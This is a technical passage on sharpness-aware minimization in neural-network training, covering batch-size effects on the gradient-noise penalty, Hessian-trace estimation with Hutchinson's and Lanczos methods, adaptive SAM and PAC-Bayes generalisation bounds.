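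The formal result compares training with a stochastic differential equation, which describes a continuous path with an average direction and random jitter. Over T/η updates, for a fixed T, the averages of smooth functions of the weights differ between the two by at most a constant times η + ρ². The result requires smooth losses and does not cover momentum.

### Both gradients must come from the same examples

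Li and colleagues argue that gradient noise cannot explain the benefit of a small m. When they computed the uphill step from a different mini-batch of the same size, nearly all of SAM's gain disappeared, even though the amount of noise was unchanged. Halving the size of that mini-batch, which adds noise, made the result worse. Adding random noise to the uphill gradient also reduced accuracy, even after they retuned the radius.

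These results fit Luo and colleagues' formula, because the noise penalty arises only when the uphill step and the gradient at its end contain the same noise. In a model with one weight and two training examples, example A might have gradient 2 and curvature 4 at the current point, and example B gradient −2 and curvature 1. The full gradient is then zero.

- **Own uphill steps.** After an unnormalised step along its own gradient, A has gradient 2 + 8ρ and B has −2 − 2ρ. The average is 3ρ, so the update moves the weight down, which reduces tr V.
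- **Uphill steps from a randomly drawn example.** A's gradient changes by +8ρ or −8ρ with equal probability, and B's by +2ρ or −2ρ. The average change is zero.
- **Full-batch uphill step.** The full gradient is zero, so nothing moves.

Independent noise in the uphill step therefore adds nothing to the penalty. In ordinary SAM it is also harmful, because the step has a fixed length ρ and the noise uses up part of it.

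The improvement from Li and colleagues' own method, VASSO, is harder to explain. VASSO takes the uphill direction from a running average of past mini-batch gradients, which makes it less noisy, and it improved on SAM by about 0.1 to 0.3 points on CIFAR-10. But the average still includes the current mini-batch's gradient. If noise dominates and is independent between updates, the correlation between the direction and the current noise is √(θ(2 − θ)), where θ is the weight of the newest gradient. This is 0.8 for θ = 0.4 and 0.995 for θ = 0.9, the two values they tried in tuning. VASSO therefore keeps most of the shared noise, but the formula does not explain why it does better than SAM.

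### What changes with normalised SAM

For ordinary SAM the penalty is on the gradient's length instead of its square, so the average motion descends

L + ρ · average of ‖∇L_G‖

The average of an unsquared length has no simple formula. Luo and colleagues prove only that it lies between ‖∇L‖ and √(‖∇L‖² + tr V/m). In the numerical example, the lower limit is 0.32, and the upper limit is 1.29 for m = 128 and 3.55 for m = 16. If the true values are close to the upper limits, cutting m by a factor of eight makes the penalty 2.8 times as large, not eight times. Luo and colleagues also show that the average length rises as m falls if the examples' gradients follow a log-concave distribution, such as the normal distribution.

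The two versions had nearly the same accuracy in their table. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found similar test errors for the two after 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10: 3.94% with normalisation and 4.15% without it, compared with 4.75% for ordinary training. The best radius was 0.2 with normalisation and 0.3 without. The unnormalised formula is therefore a reasonable guide to the effect of m while the network is still fitting the data. The two versions differ near a perfect fit, because only normalised SAM keeps its full uphill step.

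### From gradient noise to the Hessian trace

A penalty on tr V is not yet a penalty on the Hessian trace. Luo and colleagues connect them with an approximation for losses that are negative log-likelihoods, such as cross-entropy. Near a good fit,

V ≈ average of ∇Lᵢ∇Lᵢᵀ ≈ Fisher information ≈ H

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i. The first step requires the full gradient to be small compared with the gradients of single examples. The Fisher information is the average of the same products when the labels are drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities. Replacing those labels with the training labels is accurate only if the predictions match how often each label actually occurs. The last step also leaves out a part of the Hessian that contains the remaining errors.

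The condition on the labels fails for a network that fits its training set confidently. If a two-class classifier with one output z assigns probability p to an example's correct label, the example's gradient has squared length (1 − p)²‖∇z‖², while the main part of its Hessian has trace p(1 − p)‖∇z‖².

| Probability of the correct label | Squared gradient ÷ ‖∇z‖² | Hessian trace ÷ ‖∇z‖² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
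| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99 |

When the network is 99% confident in the correct label, the trace is 99 times the squared gradient. The two would be equal on average if 1% of such examples carried the other label, but a network that has fitted every training label has no such exceptions. Luo and colleagues cite experiments in which the covariance and the Hessian remained similar even far from a minimum. However, the two matrices can have similar directions and still differ greatly in size.

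The squared loss has the same problem. *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* approximates ordinary gradient noise near a perfect fit as V ≈ 2L·H, assuming that an example's loss is nearly unrelated to its output gradient. The noise penalty then becomes (ρL/m) times the Hessian trace. At a given positive loss, it is smaller when the trace is lower, but it is zero at every perfect fit, however sharp.

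This account and the theorem about single-example SAM therefore describe different stages of training:

| | Single-example theorem | Gradient-noise account |
|---|---|---|
| Examples per uphill step | 1 | Any number |
| Stage of training | After a nearly perfect fit | While errors remain |
| What decreases | The Hessian trace itself | Gradient noise, which is related to the trace |
| Movement per update | Order ηρ² | Order ηρ |
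| Number of updates covered | Order 1/(ηρ²) | Order 1/η |

The drift in the single-example theorem is of order ρ², the same order as the error allowed in the noise account. Neither result implies the other. The noise account has the advantage of covering the batch sizes people use, but it derives the Hessian trace only through approximations that get worse as the model's predictions become more confident.

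Luo and colleagues measured the trace of the gradient covariance at the end of training. It was 572 for SGD, 198 for SAM and 178 for reweighted SAM, a variant they designed to increase the noise penalty. As the theory predicts, SAM's trace was lower than SGD's, in this case by 65%. Luo and colleagues do not say which network or dataset they used for this measurement, but it may have been ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, as in the test reported beside it.

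These numbers are covariance traces, not Hessian traces. A lower covariance trace can mean a flatter minimum or a closer fit to the training data. A closer fit is probably not the reason here, since SAM tends to fit the training data less closely than SGD. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's long CIFAR-10 runs, the final training loss was 0.0034 with SAM and 0.0013 without it. Confirming that the curvature fell would require measuring the Hessian trace of the same networks.

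### Reweighted SAM

On a single processor, m-SAM is slow because it handles the groups one after another. Reweighted SAM keeps one uphill step for the whole batch and gives more weight in that step to examples with large gradients. When the full gradient is small, these are the examples with the most gradient noise. Each update has four steps:

1. Estimate the length of every example's gradient and normalise the estimates over the batch.
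2. Give example i a weight proportional to e^(λsᵢ), where sᵢ is its normalised estimate.
3. Take an uphill step of length ρ along the weighted average of the examples' gradients.
4. Compute the ordinary, unweighted gradient of the batch there and apply it to the original weights.

With λ = 0, all examples have equal weight and the method is mini-batch SAM. With λ = 0.5, the value chosen for CIFAR, an example gets e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times the weight of one whose normalised estimate is lower by 1.

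Computing every example's gradient separately would take a lot of computation, so Luo and colleagues estimate the gradients' lengths from changes in the loss. They move each weight up or down at random by a tiny amount δ, then divide the change in each example's loss by δ. On average, the square of the result is approximately the squared length of that example's gradient. The estimates are rough because they use only one random move per update. If a gradient is spread over many weights, the estimate is less than half the true length about 38% of the time.

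Reweighted SAM needs one extra forward pass, without gradients. A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so a SAM update takes about as long as six forward passes and the extra one adds about a sixth. The measured increase was 12% for ResNet-18 and 18% for ResNet-50. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, reweighted SAM reached 79.31% accuracy, about the same as m-SAM with groups of 64, but took 15.2 seconds per epoch instead of 26.4. Groups of eight reached 80.72%, so reweighting is a faster substitute for halving m but not for making m much smaller.

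### A stability bound for mini-batch SAM

Deng and Pang's 2026 analysis in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* relates the batch size to the top eigenvalue instead of the trace. It asks which minima mini-batch SAM can stay near. A minimum counts as stable if the expected loss stays within a constant multiple of its starting value when training starts close by. Every stable minimum then satisfies

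top eigenvalue ≤ ( BΓ / (2ρη²) )^(1/3)

where Γ is an upper limit on the average length of the full gradient. For Γ = 1 and ρ = η = 0.1, the bound is 40 with a batch of 128 and 20 with a batch of 16. Because of the cube root, cutting the batch size by a factor of eight only halves the bound. Doubling the radius lowers it by 21%, and doubling the learning rate lowers it by 37%.

The proof assumes a squared loss, a nearly perfect fit and a network whose outputs change linearly with the weights. It also treats Γ as fixed, although the gradient's length depends on the batch size, the radius and the learning rate. The bound is not always informative. For example, plain gradient descent with η = 0.1 is already unstable above a curvature of 2/η = 20, so a bound of 40 adds no further restriction.

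Deng and Pang found that a larger radius goes with a lower top eigenvalue, but they made these comparisons at a fixed batch size and learning rate, so the result does not test the predicted effect of either. They also pooled all 900 of their networks and compared the factor (B/(2ρη²))^(1/3) with the best test accuracy. The rank correlations were 0.905 and 0.907 for the two architectures, so settings with a higher bound, which allow sharper minima, tended to have better accuracy. This contradicts their suggestion that a lower bound may favour generalisation. One possible reason is that the combinations with the lowest bounds include large radii and high learning rates that make training worse.

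*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that ordinary SGD, like SAM, tends to reach lower curvature with small batches. At a learning rate of 0.01, the top eigenvalue settled near 200 with batches of 100, compared with about 208 for gradient descent on the full training set. With batches of 2,000, it was close to the full-batch value. An experiment therefore has to keep the batch size fixed and vary only m to isolate the effect of SAM's grouping.

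### Running SAM on several devices

In parallel training, each device usually processes its own share of the batch, and the devices then average their gradients. This lets SAM use small groups without extra computation. Each device computes an uphill step from its own examples, then computes their gradient at the perturbed point, and the devices average only these final gradients. This is m-SAM with m equal to the number of examples per device. Foret and colleagues, who trained on eight graphics processors, recommend not synchronising the perturbations. Not synchronising them also saves time, since the devices communicate once per update instead of twice.

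Software for parallel training often averages gradients automatically after every backward pass. For SAM, this averaging must be off during the first pass, or all the devices will take the same uphill step and m will equal the whole batch. As a quick test, the weights should differ across devices while perturbed and be identical again after the update.

The number of devices thus becomes a training setting. A batch of 1,024 gives m = 128 on eight devices but m = 16 on 64. Moving the same run to a different number of devices changes the strength of SAM's effect and may require retuning the radius. Reports of SAM results should state the number of examples per uphill step as well as the batch size.

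In Luo and colleagues' test on a single device, each halving of m nearly doubled the running time, because small groups leave much of the processor idle. Reducing m from 128 to 32 raised accuracy by 1.1 points and took 3.7 times as long. Reducing it from 16 to 8 added another 0.25 points. Before reducing m, it is worth checking whether a larger network or a longer run would raise accuracy more in the same time.

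Much less extra computation is needed when the batch is too large for the device's memory and the software already processes it in pieces. The software can then take a separate uphill step for each piece, which requires no more passes through the network than sharing one step across the whole batch.

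## Measuring the Hessian trace of a trained network

Gradient-covariance traces cannot replace a measurement of the Hessian trace, but the full Hessian is too large to build. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian has about 120 trillion entries and would fill nearly 500 terabytes. Random vectors can be used to estimate the trace without building the matrix.

### Hutchinson's method

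Let z be a vector of random signs, with each entry +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then

zᵀHz = (sum of Hᵢᵢzᵢ²) + (sum over i ≠ j of Hᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ)

Every zᵢ² is 1, so the first sum is exactly the trace. The products zᵢzⱼ are +1 and −1 equally often, so the second sum averages to zero. The method therefore goes as follows:

1. Draw a random sign vector z.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss in a form that the software can differentiate again.
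3. Take the dot product g·z, which is a single number, and differentiate it with respect to the weights while holding z constant. The result is Hz.
4. Compute z·Hz.
5. Repeat with new vectors and average the results.

*Regularizing Deep Neural Networks with Stochastic Estimators of Hessian Trace* (2022) notes that each draw needs only two gradients and two dot products. The *PyHessian* package (2019) implements the method.

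The matrix H with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) has trace 2 + 3 = 5. For z = (1, 1), Hz is (3, 4) and the draw zᵀHz is 7. For z = (1, −1), Hz is (1, −2) and the draw is 3. The other two sign vectors repeat these values, so the mean of the four draws is 5, equal to the trace.

The same products also give the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which equals the sum of its squared entries. It is the mean squared length of Hz, here (25 + 5)/2 = 15. *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms* (Tahmasebi, Soleymani and colleagues, 2024) estimates it this way and gives an example where the trace misses curvature. The loss ½(x₁² − x₂²) is a saddle whose Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the trace is zero everywhere, but the sum of squared eigenvalues is 2.

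### How many draws are enough

With random signs, the variance of one draw is twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries. In the example this is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, which matches draws that fall 2 above or below the mean. If the entries of z come from a normal distribution instead, the sum also includes the squared diagonal entries, and the variance rises to 2 × 15 = 30. *FAM* (2023) cites a proof that random signs give the smallest variance. The advantage can be small when the off-diagonal entries of a network's Hessian dominate.

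A single draw is noisy, and the usual remedy is to average many (Skorski, 2020, *A Modern Analysis of Hutchinson's Trace Estimator*). Averaging n draws divides the variance by n. In the example, getting the standard error down to 5% of the trace takes 64 draws.

Nobody knows the off-diagonal entries of a real network's Hessian, but if no eigenvalue is negative, the standard error as a share of the trace is at most

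√(2λ₁ / (n · Tr H))

where λ₁ is the top eigenvalue. The table gives these upper limits.

| Top eigenvalue as a share of the trace | Error with 100 draws | Draws for a 5% error | Draws for a 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14% | 800 | 20,000 |
| 20% | 6.3% | 160 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 1.4% | 8 | 200 |

In practice, the standard deviation of n draws, divided by √n, estimates the error. Skorski's analysis assumes that the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, which is false for neural networks away from a minimum. When positive and negative eigenvalues nearly cancel, the error can be many times the trace.

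One Hessian-vector product over all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images takes about as long as one or two epochs of SGD, so using 100 random vectors can take as long as the whole training run. Tahmasebi and colleagues used 100 random vectors but only 1,280 training examples, which cuts the work by a factor of 39. Using a fixed subset adds a sampling error that more random vectors cannot reduce. For example, if one example in a thousand has a very large trace, the subset may contain one such example or none. Drawing new examples with each random vector z means that more draws reduce both this error and the error from the random vectors.

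A cheap check uses no second derivatives at all. Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023), in *CR-SAM*, use the approximation

zᵀHz ≈ [L(w + δz) + L(w − δz) − 2L(w)] / δ²

which needs only loss values. If the two methods disagree badly, δ may be too large, or the loss may have kinks, which automatic second derivatives ignore. Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, did a similar test on three trained networks: one for handwritten digits, one for text and one for graphs. They added normal noise of standard deviation σ to the weights 100 times and averaged the rise in loss. It agreed with ½σ² times the Hessian trace to within 3%.

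### The Lanczos method for the top eigenvalue and the spectrum

The Lanczos method keeps all of its products with H, whereas power iteration, which Eigen-SAM uses, keeps only the latest. The Lanczos method starts from a random vector of length 1. At each step it multiplies the newest vector by H, subtracts the result's components along the earlier vectors, and rescales the remainder to length 1. After k steps, a k × k matrix T describes how H acts on these k vectors, and the largest eigenvalue of T approximates that of H.

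If H is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), two Lanczos steps from (1, 1)/√2 give T with rows (3.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). T has the same eigenvalues as H, 3.618 and 1.382. Power iteration from the same starting vector, also with two matrix-vector products, estimates the largest eigenvalue as 3.6.

T also gives an estimate of the whole spectrum. Each eigenvalue of T is weighted by the squared first entry of its eigenvector. Here the weights are 0.947 for 3.618 and 0.053 for 1.382, although the true spectrum has one eigenvalue at each of these values and so should weight them equally. Starting from (1, −1)/√2 swaps the weights, and averaging the two runs gives one half each. An estimate from a single starting vector can therefore be very inaccurate. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) replaces each eigenvalue with a narrow bell curve to produce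 a smooth density, and its method scales to networks with more than ten million parameters.

The weighted mean of the eigenvalues of T is 3.5 for the first start. Multiplying it by the number of weights, 2, gives 7, the same value as Hutchinson's draw for z = (1, 1). Anyone who computes a spectrum can thus get the trace from the same computation. The method needs a lot of memory, because rounding errors spoil it unless the software stores all the vectors and keeps them perpendicular. For ResNet-18, 100 vectors take up about 4.4 gigabytes.

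Hutchinson's products also limit the top eigenvalue without a Lanczos run. Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*, use the inequality

λ₁ ≤ mean of the eigenvalues + √(d − 1) · their standard deviation

where d is the number of weights. The mean follows from the trace, and the standard deviation from the trace and the sum of squares. In the example the bound is 2.5 + 1.118 = 3.618, which is exact, as it always is for two weights. With millions of weights it can be loose. If 100 eigenvalues equal 1 and the rest are zero, the bound is about 10.

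### Choices that change the number

Two people can measure the same network correctly and get Hessian traces that differ by orders of magnitude. The simplest reason is that they define the loss differently. Omae and colleagues sum the losses of all the examples, while most work on SAM averages them. With 50,000 examples, the trace for the summed loss is 50,000 times as large.

Weight decay has a large effect on the measured trace. A penalty of (c/2)‖w‖² adds c to every diagonal entry of the Hessian, which raises the top eigenvalue by c and the trace by c times the number of weights. For ResNet-18 with c = 0.0005, the top eigenvalue rises by 0.0005 and the trace by about 5,500. Since the theory of SAM concerns the training loss, the measurement should leave the penalty out.

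The trace also depends on which examples are used to compute the loss. Wu and colleagues tracked ResNet-18 during SAM training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found curvature up to 50 times higher on the test set than on the training set. The theorems about SAM and the trace apply to the training loss, so a test-set trace does not check them directly. The choice between original and augmented training images may also matter, because a network may fit the originals much more closely than the shifted and mirrored copies it trained on.

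With batch normalisation, an example's loss depends on the other examples in its batch. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* therefore defines the loss batch by batch, so the measured Hessian depends on the batch size. Freezing the normalisation statistics, as at test time, avoids this, but it gives a different function of the weights with a different Hessian and removes the invariance to the scale of the weights. *A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that batch normalisation lowers curvature in ResNet-18 and DenseNet models on CIFAR-10. A difference in the size of the weights could explain part of this reduction.

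The trace also depends on the stage of training. *A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks* found that it falls over training, while Wu and colleagues saw it rise and then fall under SAM. *Stochastic trace estimation for parameter-dependent matrices applied to spectral density approximation* (2025) found that the Hessian eigenvalues of a network with 6,782 weights, trained on handwritten digits, moved towards zero during training. A comparison between SAM and SGD should use the same epoch and report both training losses.

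### Why confident predictions shrink the Hessian

Much of the fall in the Hessian trace late in training can come from the cross-entropy loss, which flattens out for large outputs. In a two-class classifier with output s, an example's trace is mainly p(1 − p)‖∇s‖², where p is the probability of the correct label, so it shrinks as p approaches 1.

Suppose s = 5, so that p = 0.9933. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every output of the network, which raises p to 0.99995 and reduces p(1 − p) by a factor of 146. The squared output gradient grows at most fourfold, so the example's trace falls by a factor of at least 36. A network can therefore become much "flatter" while its predicted classes stay the same.

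This may also explain most of the gap between training and test data. If p is 0.9999 on every training image, the average of p(1 − p) is 0.0001. If 5% of the test images have p = 0.5 and the rest have p = 0.9999, the average is 0.0126, 126 times as high.

Wu and colleagues divide the trace by the length of the gradient. They argue that the ordinary trace falls late in training even though SAM's one-step estimate of sharpness gets less accurate, which they take as a sign of growing curvature. But the estimate can get less accurate while the curvature stays constant. On the earlier loss ½(10w₁² + w₂²) with ρ = 0.05, a step along the gradient produces the full worst-case rise at (0, 1) but only about a tenth of it close to (0, 0). Measured on the training set, the normalised trace also goes to infinity at every perfect fit with non-zero curvature, so it cannot rank minimisers.

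Label smoothing trains the network towards a probability p somewhat below 1 for the correct class, which keeps p(1 − p) from approaching zero. With two classes and a target of 0.95, p(1 − p) settles at 0.0475, about 475 times its value at p = 0.9999. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, label smoothing gave a lower trace than plain SGD on four of six datasets and a slightly higher trace on the other two. The output gradients probably shrank at the same time, so smoothing's effect on the trace is hard to predict.

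The confidence effect mostly raises SAM's trace relative to SGD's. When p is close to 1, an example's loss is about 1 − p, so the trace is roughly the loss times the squared output gradient. SAM tends to end with a higher training loss than SGD, so with equal output gradients its trace would be higher. If SAM's training-set trace is lower despite a higher training loss, overconfidence cannot be the reason.

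### Spectra and traces after training with SAM

Foret and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without SAM and computed the Hessian spectra with the Lanczos method. They left out batch normalisation because it makes the Hessian harder to interpret. At the end of training, the top eigenvalue was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. The ratio of the largest to the fifth-largest eigenvalue reached 11.4 without SAM and 2.6 with it. If these ratios also hold at the end of training, the fifth eigenvalue fell from about 2.1 to 0.4, a factor of five or six, while the top eigenvalue fell by a factor of 24. In that case, the trace may have fallen far less than the top eigenvalue, but they did not report the trace.

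Other experiments also focus on the largest eigenvalues. *SAM operates far from home* (2023) trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with a squared loss and unnormalised SAM, and found that a larger radius kept the top eigenvalue smaller. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and the Edge of Stability* tracked the leading eigenvalues of a convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with similar results. Zhou and colleagues also used the top eigenvalue, as did Deng and Pang.

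Direct comparisons of the Hessian trace under SAM and SGD are much rarer. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-34 on six image datasets for 60 epochs, with five random seeds, and chose SAM's radius from 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. Wu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from scratch in three runs of 200 epochs each and measured the trace on the test set.

| Study | Data | Batch size | Trace, SGD | Trace, SAM | Change |
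|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 32 | 4,128 | 2,429 | −41% |
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 32 | 13,188 | 9,227 | −30% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Aircraft | 32 | 5,471 | 4,499 | −18% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Caltech-256 (objects) | 32 | 3,674 | 3,285 | −11% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Indoor scenes | 32 | 3,629 | 3,159 | −13% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Retina scans | 32 | 28,607 | 15,444 | −46% |
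| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, test set | 128 | 32,674 | 14,177 | −57% |

The trace fell in all seven comparisons, each time by more than the reported spread between runs. These falls are small compared with the 24-fold drop in the top eigenvalue that Foret and colleagues found, but the networks and training methods differ too much to compare the results directly.

Zhang and colleagues also varied SAM's radius on one dataset. The trace fell steadily from 4,920 at ρ = 0.001 to 3,028 at ρ = 0.05, as it should if SAM causes the reduction. The dataset is probably indoor scenes, because the trace at ρ = 0.02 is the same as SAM's trace on indoor scenes in their main comparison. SAM with a radius of 0.001 should behave almost like SGD, yet its trace is 36% above the 3,629 reported for SGD on indoor scenes. Some other difference between the runs may have changed the trace by more than the 13% that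 separates SAM from SGD on this dataset.

The unnormalised variant had a lower trace than ordinary SAM on all six datasets. The near-minimum theory, in which only ordinary SAM keeps drifting, predicts the opposite. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy may never get close enough to a perfect fit for this drift to matter. If so, the penalty on gradient noise, which acts earlier, would be the better explanation.

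Zhang and colleagues' own method produced Hessian traces 10% to 43% lower than SAM's, with the same amount of computation. At each step, it draws normal noise U and averages the gradients at w + U and w − U, which approximately minimises the loss plus ½σ² times the trace. In *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Bruno, Hwang and colleagues (2025) also train with randomly perturbed weights. They report a lower trace and top eigenvalue than SGD for ResNet-34 on a version of CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors, but they did not measure the curvature of their SAM-trained networks.

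Most of the curvature evidence for SAM is about the top eigenvalue. The evidence about the trace comes from seven comparisons in two studies, all with ResNet image classifiers and ordinary mini-batches. Neither study tested batch size one, the only case in which the single-example theorem applies. The closest test is an experiment by Ahn and colleagues, who started a related algorithm from a deliberately bad minimum.

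### The same function with a different trace

The objection that Dinh and colleagues raised in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* applies even to a perfect measurement. In the model with output f = ab, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but the Hessian traces are 2 and 100.01. At (k, 1/k) the trace is k² + 1/k², which grows without limit as k increases.

ReLU networks have the same freedom. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying all its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. Every trained ReLU network therefore has copies with the same test error and an arbitrarily large trace, so a large trace does not by itself imply poor generalisation. Training may never reach these lopsided copies, and comparing two optimisers from the same starting weights may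 still be informative. But part of any difference in trace between them could come from the balance of weights between layers rather than the functions the networks have learned.

A measure that ignores such rescaling would avoid the problem. Tahmasebi and colleagues propose the determinant of the Hessian, the product of its eigenvalues. In the model with two weights, the determinant is zero at every minimiser, as it is for any network whose minimisers form a surface. They suggest using only the non-zero eigenvalues, but in the two-weight model the product of these equals the trace, so the problem with rescaling remains.

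### Adaptive sharpness and adaptive SAM

Kwon and colleagues (2021) gave a more successful reply in *ASAM*. They measure each weight's displacement relative to the weight's own size. Let T be the diagonal matrix with entries |wᵢ|. Adaptive sharpness is

max over ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) − L(w)

A large weight may move far and a small one only a little. Writing ε = Tu turns the limit into ‖u‖ ≤ ρ, and the gradient with respect to u is T∇L(w). SAM's one-step solution in terms of u, converted back to ε, gives the uphill step of adaptive SAM:

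ε̂ = ρ T²∇L(w) / ‖T∇L(w)‖

The rest of the update is the same as in SAM. Implementations add a small constant to each |wᵢ| so that weights near zero can still move. Because ρ now limits relative changes, its values are larger. Tahmasebi and colleagues used 0.5 to 1 for adaptive SAM and 0.05 to 0.1 for SAM.

In the model with two weights, an adaptive step with ρ = 0.05 increases both a and b by 3.5%. At both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), this raises the output from 1 to 1.072 and the loss from 0 to 0.0026. An ordinary SAM step of the same radius also raises the loss by 0.0026 at (1, 1), but raises it by 0.125 at (10, 0.1). The adaptive counterpart of the Hessian trace is the sum of wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ, which equals a²b² + b²a² = 2 at every minimiser, where ab = 1.

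Because of this invariance, the gradient after the adaptive step is still perpendicular to the curve of perfect fits, so adaptive SAM with a small learning rate does not drift from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1). In this model, ordinary SAM finds flatter solutions only by rescaling the weights, which does not change the sharpness that adaptive SAM measures.

In real networks trained on Zhang and colleagues' six datasets, the ordinary Hessian trace after adaptive SAM was within 9% of the trace after SAM, sometimes above it and sometimes below. If SAM lowered the trace only by rebalancing layers, adaptive SAM should have lowered it much less. The results suggest that most of the reduction has another cause, although these runs also used weight decay, which balances layers too.

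Adaptive sharpness accounts only for rescaling, as Tahmasebi and colleagues note. In a linear network with two hidden units and output a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, the weights a = b = (1, 0) and a = b = (0.707, 0.707) compute the same function, because rotating a and b by the same angle leaves the output unchanged. Their ordinary traces are both 2, but their adaptive traces are 2 and 1. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have the same kind of symmetry in their attention layers, where two weight matrices can enter only through their product. Tahmasebi and colleagues describe later methods that cover more of these symmetries by using the Fisher information to define the neighbourhood, but they consider those methods limited to classification in practice.

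Adaptive sharpness also doesn't correct for the drop in the trace when predictions become more confident. In the earlier example, doubling the last layer's weights multiplies the adaptive squared gradient by 4 but divides p(1 − p) by 146, so the adaptive trace still falls by a factor of about 36.

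## What generalisation bounds say about SAM and the trace

A correct measurement of the Hessian trace does not show whether a lower trace leads to a lower loss on new data. Generalisation bounds are theorems that address this question by giving an upper limit on the loss on new data. The limit holds with high probability over the random draw of the training set. It is usually the training loss plus a complexity term that shrinks as the number of training examples n grows.

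A correct generalisation bound can be too loose to be useful. For example, an upper limit of 5 on a loss that always lies between 0 and 1 rules nothing out. A smaller upper limit for SAM than for SGD also does not prove that SAM's test loss is lower, because each true loss can lie anywhere below its limit.

### From random perturbations to the trace

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to randomly chosen weights. Before seeing the data, one fixes a probability distribution P over the weights, the prior. After training, one picks another distribution Q, the posterior, such as normal noise around the trained weights. In the form that Foret and colleagues use, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

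average new-data loss under Q ≤ average training loss under Q + √( (KL + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much Q differs from P. It is large if the weights have to be specified precisely, so the bound resembles Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument from description length.

Let P be normal noise of variance σ² around the starting weights and Q the same noise around the trained weights w. KL is then the squared distance between the two centres divided by 2σ². In the second-order expansion of the training loss, the gradient term averages to zero and the curvature term gives the trace, as in Hutchinson's method:

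average training loss under Q ≈ L(w) + ½σ² Tr H

More noise raises this term but lowers KL. Suppose n = 50,000, δ = 0.05, the trace is 1,000, and training moved the weights a distance of 1.

| σ | Rise in training loss, ½σ² Tr H | Complexity term | Total above L(w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.447 | 0.460 |
| 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.224 | 0.274 |
| 0.013 | 0.085 | 0.172 | 0.257 |
| 0.02 | 0.200 | 0.112 | 0.312 |
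| 0.05 | 1.250 | 0.046 | 1.296 |

If the trace were 250, the best σ would be about 0.021 and the total would fall to 0.162. A flatter minimum tolerates more noise, so the weights need less precision and the bound is lower. (The prior must not depend on the data, so a full proof picks σ from a list fixed in advance, at a small cost.)

### The theorem that motivated SAM

Foret and colleagues proved that for any radius ρ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

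new-data loss at w ≤ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) + √( [k ln(1 + c‖w‖²/ρ²) + 4 ln(n/δ) + smaller terms] / (n − 1) )

where k is the number of weights and c = (1 + √(ln n / k))², which is almost 1 in a large network. The proof goes from the PAC-Bayes bound to this one in five steps:

1. Centre the prior at zero and the posterior at w, with noise of standard deviation σ on each weight.
2. Choose the width of the prior from a fixed list, which keeps KL below about ½k ln(1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ²)).
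3. Set ρ = σ(√k + √(ln n)). Noise in k dimensions nearly always has a length close to σ√k, so it stays within the radius with probability at least 1 − 1/√n.
4. Replace the average training loss within the radius by the largest.
5. Assume that noise does not lower the loss on new data, and replace the perturbed weights on the left-hand side by w.

Up to step 3, the bound contains an average over random directions, which depends on the trace. Step 4 replaces that average with the value in the worst direction. Near a minimiser, the average rise in loss depends on the trace divided by the number of weights, k, while the largest rise depends on the top eigenvalue. If a network has 11 million weights and its top eigenvalue is 20% of the trace, the largest rise is 2.2 million times the average. The theorem remains true after the replacement, but it is much weaker. The proof therefore supports a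 low trace more directly than it supports SAM's stated objective.

The trace reappears when the worst case is computed separately for each example, because the average rise in loss at a perfect fit is then about ½ρ² Tr H, as Wen and colleagues showed. The theorem also holds with this average, because giving each example its own worst displacement cannot lower the total. This version is still about k times the average over random displacements, but it ranks perfect fits in the same order.

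The complexity term is far too large for real networks. With 11 million weights, 50,000 examples, ρ = 0.05 and a weight vector of length 10, it is about 48. It drops below 1 only if the weight vector is shorter than about 0.0034. In the objective they minimised, Foret and colleagues replaced this term with a multiple of ‖w‖², which is ordinary weight decay. The theorem motivated SAM's design, but it guarantees nothing about the networks people train with SAM.

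### From perturbed weights to the trained ones

PAC-Bayes guarantees apply to perturbed weights, but people use the trained weights themselves. Foret and colleagues extend the guarantee to the trained weights with the assumption in step 5. To second order, this assumption requires only that the Hessian trace of the loss on new data is not negative, which is plausible at the end of training but may not hold everywhere.

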